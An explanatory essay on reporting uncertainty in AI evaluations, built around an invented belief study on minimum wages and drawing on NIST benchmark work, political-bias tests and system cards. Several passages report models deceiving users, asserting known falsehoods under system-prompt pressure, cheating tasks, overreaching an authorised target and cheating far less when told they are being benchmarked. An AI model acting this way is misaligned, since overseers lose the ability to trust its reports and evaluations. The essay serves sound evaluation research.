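Suppose the researcher has tested the minimum-wage claim on the model with ten personas, five wordings and four repeats, and the main study gives the same figures as the pilot. The average stated probability is 66%. She now has to report a margin of error, which could be two or twelve percentage points, depending on what it covers.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

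Anyone who tests a model on questions with known answers has a similar choice. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addressed it in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3, February 2026). Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues define *benchmark accuracy* there as a model's performance on the exact questions in a test, and *generalized accuracy* as its performance on all the similar questions the test could have contained.

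Two models could each attempt 100 questions ten times and get 83% right, yet have different standard errors. The first always answers the same 83 questions correctly and fails the other 17. Its benchmark accuracy has no uncertainty, because it would score 83% again on the same test. But another 100 questions of the same kind might include more hard ones, so its generalized accuracy has a standard error of 3.8 points, however many attempts it makes. The second model has an 83% chance of answering each question correctly. Its score varies only by chance, so the standard error is 1.2 points for both kinds of accuracy, and more attempts would reduce it.

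Real results lie between these extremes. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, describes two tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard test on which a set of models scored roughly 83% on average. One consists of word problems about simple tables, and the other involves judging whether logical statements are valid. On the table task, the models were more consistent on each question, but their accuracy varied more from question to question. Extra attempts at each question would therefore help more on the logic task, while extra questions would help more on the table task.

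Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on BIG-Bench Hard, the multilingual test Global-MMLU Lite, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. They compared three ways of calculating an interval. The simplest divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. The second also doesn't use regression, but it uses repeated attempts at each question. The third is a generalized linear mixed model, the same kind of model as the logit equations for the minimum wage.

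On GPQA-Diamond, the three methods gave similar accuracies but different intervals. For benchmark accuracy, the simple method's intervals were much too wide because it counts variation from sampling questions, although the benchmark's questions are fixed. For generalized accuracy, its intervals were valid but the widest of the three, and the mixed model's were the narrowest. NIST points out that the mixed model is more precise because it makes more assumptions, though it gives analysts ways to check some of them. Two language models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so the result of a comparison can depend on which accuracy is estimated.

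The mixed model also estimates each question's difficulty, which can expose faulty questions. On GPQA-Diamond, the chemistry questions were especially hard for the models. The question writers' difficulty labels poorly predicted which questions were hard for the models.

### When there is no correct answer

A researcher estimating beliefs chooses between narrow and broad inference, with contexts in place of questions. Narrow inference estimates the average over the study's 50 contexts, which corresponds to benchmark accuracy, and broad inference estimates the population-level belief, which corresponds to generalized accuracy. The researcher may also want to generalise to new wordings but not to new personas.

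| What the conclusion is about | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| These ten personas in these five wordings | 1.1 | 64 to 68 |
| These ten personas in any equivalent wording | 3.8 | 59 to 73 |
| The whole population of personas and wordings | 6.1 | 54 to 78 |

All three intervals are correct for the same 200 answers. Reporting "66, plus or minus 2" without saying which row it comes from would mislead most readers, because few care about those 50 contexts in particular.

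Some of NIST's approach needs changing, though. Test writers have a fair idea of what counts as another chemistry question of the same kind, but there is no shared idea of what counts as a similar persona, so the researcher has to define the population of personas herself. She also needs a separate estimate and interval for each claim, because she can't average over claims as evaluators average over questions. Correct answers in chemistry and physics both count towards accuracy, but if the minimum-wage claim gets a probability of 66% and a claim about rent control gets 30%, the average of 48% isn't a degree of belief in anything.

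An answer key also helps detect bad questions. If every strong model fails one question, the key may be wrong. If one wording of the minimum-wage claim gets much higher probabilities than the rest, that wording may have changed the claim's meaning, or the model may be that sensitive to phrasing. The researcher can't tell which from the size of the deviation, and so should print the wording and let readers judge.

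A model that answers differently as different characters may just be following its instructions, so variation between personas isn't necessarily a fault. The reported result should therefore include the spread between personas as well as the average.

### What developers publish

Many evaluators don't report uncertainty. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites a count in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics. One exception is *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), which fits mixed models with a random intercept for each prompt and gives 95% intervals for its effects on yes-or-no outcomes such as accuracy. It also corrects its main tests for multiple comparisons and labels the others exploratory. A belief study that compares many pairs of personas should do the same.

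AI companies publish their own test results in *system cards*, documents that accompany new models. Recent cards deal mostly with capabilities and behaviour. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) from OpenAI includes tests of whether the model deceives users about its coding or about a broken search tool. OpenAI's newest card, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), also has a section on deception. The alignment assessment in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers cheating and overreach by models. None of these evaluations measures what a model believes about a disputed question.

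The closest existing evaluation is a test of political even-handedness. Anthropic has reported political bias for each of its models since February 2025, using pairs of prompts that make a request on the same topic from opposing political perspectives. The automated version uses 1,350 pairs covering 150 topics and nine types of task, according to the news article *Anthropic Releases New Evaluation Showing Claude’s Political Even-Handedness*. Fortune (2025) reported the results as a single percentage for each model: 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

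A rough interval is easy to add. If the 1,350 results were independent, the margin of error on Claude's 94% would be 1.3 points either way. If the nine results for each topic always agreed, there would be only 150 independent results and the margin would be 3.8 points. The actual margin is probably in between. Claude's gap of two or three points from Grok and Gemini is therefore small enough to need a proper analysis, but Llama's score is clearly lower.

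Neither margin covers the wording of the prompts or the choice of grader. There seems to be one pair for each combination of the 150 topics and nine tasks, 1,350 in all, and a different phrasing of the same request might get a different result. A Claude model graded the answers, and in Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 regraded a sample of 250 prompts. The two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one response sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. The 66% therefore depends partly on what counts as even-handed.

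OpenAI has a similar test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. The prompts on each topic differ in political slant, so they are not paraphrases, and averaging over them would hide the most useful finding. OpenAI's models stayed close to objective on neutral or slightly slanted prompts but showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. OpenAI reported the result by type of prompt, which is equivalent to reporting a fixed effect for slant.

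In both tests, the user's request supplies the political perspective, and the model answers as the default assistant. That is a sensible population for a company whose customers mostly talk to the assistant. But the tests reveal little about belief, because a model could be 90% sure that minimum wages reduce employment and still write equally good essays for and against them.

Honesty tests come closer to measuring belief because they compare what a model asserts with what it knows. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. It more often asserts something it knows to be false when the system prompt (the operator's instructions) calls for it and it judges the falsehood to be fairly harmless. Averaging over system prompts would hide this effect of context.

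The card's summary also describes the model's accuracy on factual questions as slightly below its predecessor's but "within error bars". Anthropic does not explain there whether the error bars allow for the choice of questions or only for chance, which is the ambiguity Keller and colleagues wanted to remove. Anthropic has since released a newer version of the model, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

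Headline results often come without an interval. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it said an older model had gone beyond its authorised target in 48% of attempts at a difficult or impossible task, compared with 0% for Astra. A model that never fails in 50 attempts could still have a true failure rate of nearly 6%, even if every future prompt came from the same test. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings.

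Governments are still developing their guidance. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft, AI 800-2, in January 2026, with comments open until March 31. The draft covers how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results. No final version seems to have appeared. In July, a best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, referred readers to AI 800-2 for tests of AI agents and excluded the interpretation of results from its scope.

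Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) shows where the NIST draft falls short for estimating beliefs. The draft lists chance in the model's answers and the sampling of test questions as two sources of variation that add together. It notes that prompt format can also affect results, but allows analyses that don't account for it. In the minimum-wage study, differences in wording alone contribute about a third of the variance of the overall average.

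The Princeton researchers ask NIST to recommend that evaluators repeat runs, test equivalent rewordings of prompts, and report how much each changes the results. They base this on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, in which accuracy had improved steadily but reliability only slightly. They also want developers to release transcripts, a practice the draft calls emerging. If a belief study published every answer, readers could recalculate the average with different weights.

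### An attempt to reword alignment tests

Participants in ARENA, an AI safety training programme, spent five days in 2026 studying the effect of rewording tests of a model's alignment. They used MASK, an honesty test that also appears in Anthropic's card; APE, which tests whether a model will try to persuade people of something; and their own sycophancy test. GPT-4o-mini produced 26 variations of each original prompt, with changes ranging from typos and formatting to tone and framing. Fourteen models answered each original 20 times and each variation four times, and other models scored the answers.

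The participants expected larger models to be less sensitive to rewording, and deeper changes to have larger effects than superficial ones. They found no clear support for either idea, and most effects differed between tests and between models. However, presenting a request as hypothetical consistently increased sycophancy. The increase was larger in less capable models, but this relationship depended mainly on a few weak Llama models.

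Rewording had some effect. In the sycophancy test, scores for almost all the models changed more between wordings than between repeats of the original prompt. Most models showed the same pattern in MASK and APE, though the evidence there was weaker.

One would expect such noisy results from this design. MASK and APE gave yes-or-no scores, and a rate based on four such scores can have a standard error of 25 points. Many scores were also close to 0 or 1, which left little room for change in one direction. The larger problem is that the project used only two original prompts each for MASK and APE, and three for sycophancy. The participants chose so few to make room for the repeats, and they acknowledge that this limits how far their findings generalise. More original prompts and fewer repeats would have revealed more about alignment tests in general for the same budget. A mixed model with terms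 for the original prompt, the variation and the language model could then have pooled the small samples.

The participants also noticed basic errors in other people's reports of alignment tests. Some results had more decimal places than their uncertainty justified, and some error bars extended past 100%. The participants recommended a standard set of statistical tools and gave HiBayES as an example of what it might look like.

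### A model report

Here is how the researcher could report her result. The details of the sampling are invented, like the figures.

> When asked how likely it is that raising a city's minimum wage reduces employment there, the model gives an average probability of 66%. The approximate 95% interval, 54% to 78%, allows for the choice of personas and wordings as well as for chance. The answer depends heavily on the persona. We estimate that 95% of personas in the population have averages between about 37% and 95%, but this range is uncertain because it comes from only ten personas. Of the variance in single answers, 41% is between personas, 12% between wordings, 7% due to the interaction of the two and 41% between repeats. (The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.) The population is working adults in American cities, with equal weight on each of 150 occupations. We drew ten occupations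 at random, and five wordings at random from 24 that two economists had judged equivalent. The model answered four times for each of the 50 combinations of persona and wording, without reasoning first, and never refused. We collected the answers in random order during one week in June 2026, each in a new conversation, using one dated version of the model at its default temperature. We did not sample the default assistant, languages other than English, long conversations, prompts that contain evidence about the claim, or other answer formats, so the 66% may not apply to any of them.

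The first two ranges are easy to confuse. The interval from 54 to 78 describes uncertainty about the average, and it would shrink towards a single number as the study added more personas and wordings. The range from 37 to 95 describes how much personas differ, and it would stay about as wide however large the study became. A company deploying the model as one character needs the second range, because its character could easily average 45% or 85%.

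The warning about ten personas is needed because, as with the pilot, the true standard deviation between personas could be anywhere from 10 to 27 points. The range would run from 46% to 86% if it were 10, and from 13% to well past 100% if it were 27, in which case the researcher would have to switch to the Beta model. Without the warning, the reported range would look more exact than it is, since it is an estimate under one set of assumptions.

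Reports should include the exact prompts, because a single line can change the result substantially. In a quick experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The post describes its results as very tentative, and the added sentence isn't a paraphrase, since it gives the model new information. But a reader who saw only a summary of the prompt could not have known which of the two Fable 5.2 rates to expect.

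### What the longer report costs

The one-line alternative is "The model is 66% sure that minimum wages reduce employment." This is short, but its main danger is that readers can easily compare it with other models' scores without knowing how uncertain the comparison is. Suppose another model scores 58% in a separate study of the same size, with its own personas and wordings and the same variances. The eight-point difference has a standard error of about 8.6 points, so the ranking could easily be the other way round, and readers can't tell this from the two scores alone.

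Asking 200 times instead of once adds only a modest cost when the answers are short. The ARENA participants paid roughly $80 for a final run of about 12,000 answers, going by the numbers in their design. At that price, 200 answers cost a little over a dollar, and a study of 100 claims would cost about $130 per model. Long reasoning or agent tasks would cost far more. Labor is likely to be the larger expense in a belief study, since somebody has to define the population, write two dozen wordings and find two economists to check them.

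The longer report also depends on more assumptions. The researcher has assumed that personas follow a normal curve, that each occupation deserves equal weight and that the 24 wordings are equivalent, and a critic can dispute any of these. The one-line score avoids the first assumption by leaving out the spread, but readers who take it as the model's belief in general are assuming that the tested contexts represent all the others.

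For readers who would find four paragraphs of figures too much, the first paragraph of the model report is enough, as long as it keeps the interval and an explanation of what the interval covers. A developer who reruns the same 50 prompts after every update to check for changes needs only the average and the narrow margin of two points. A press release that presents that average as what the model believes should give the wider interval.
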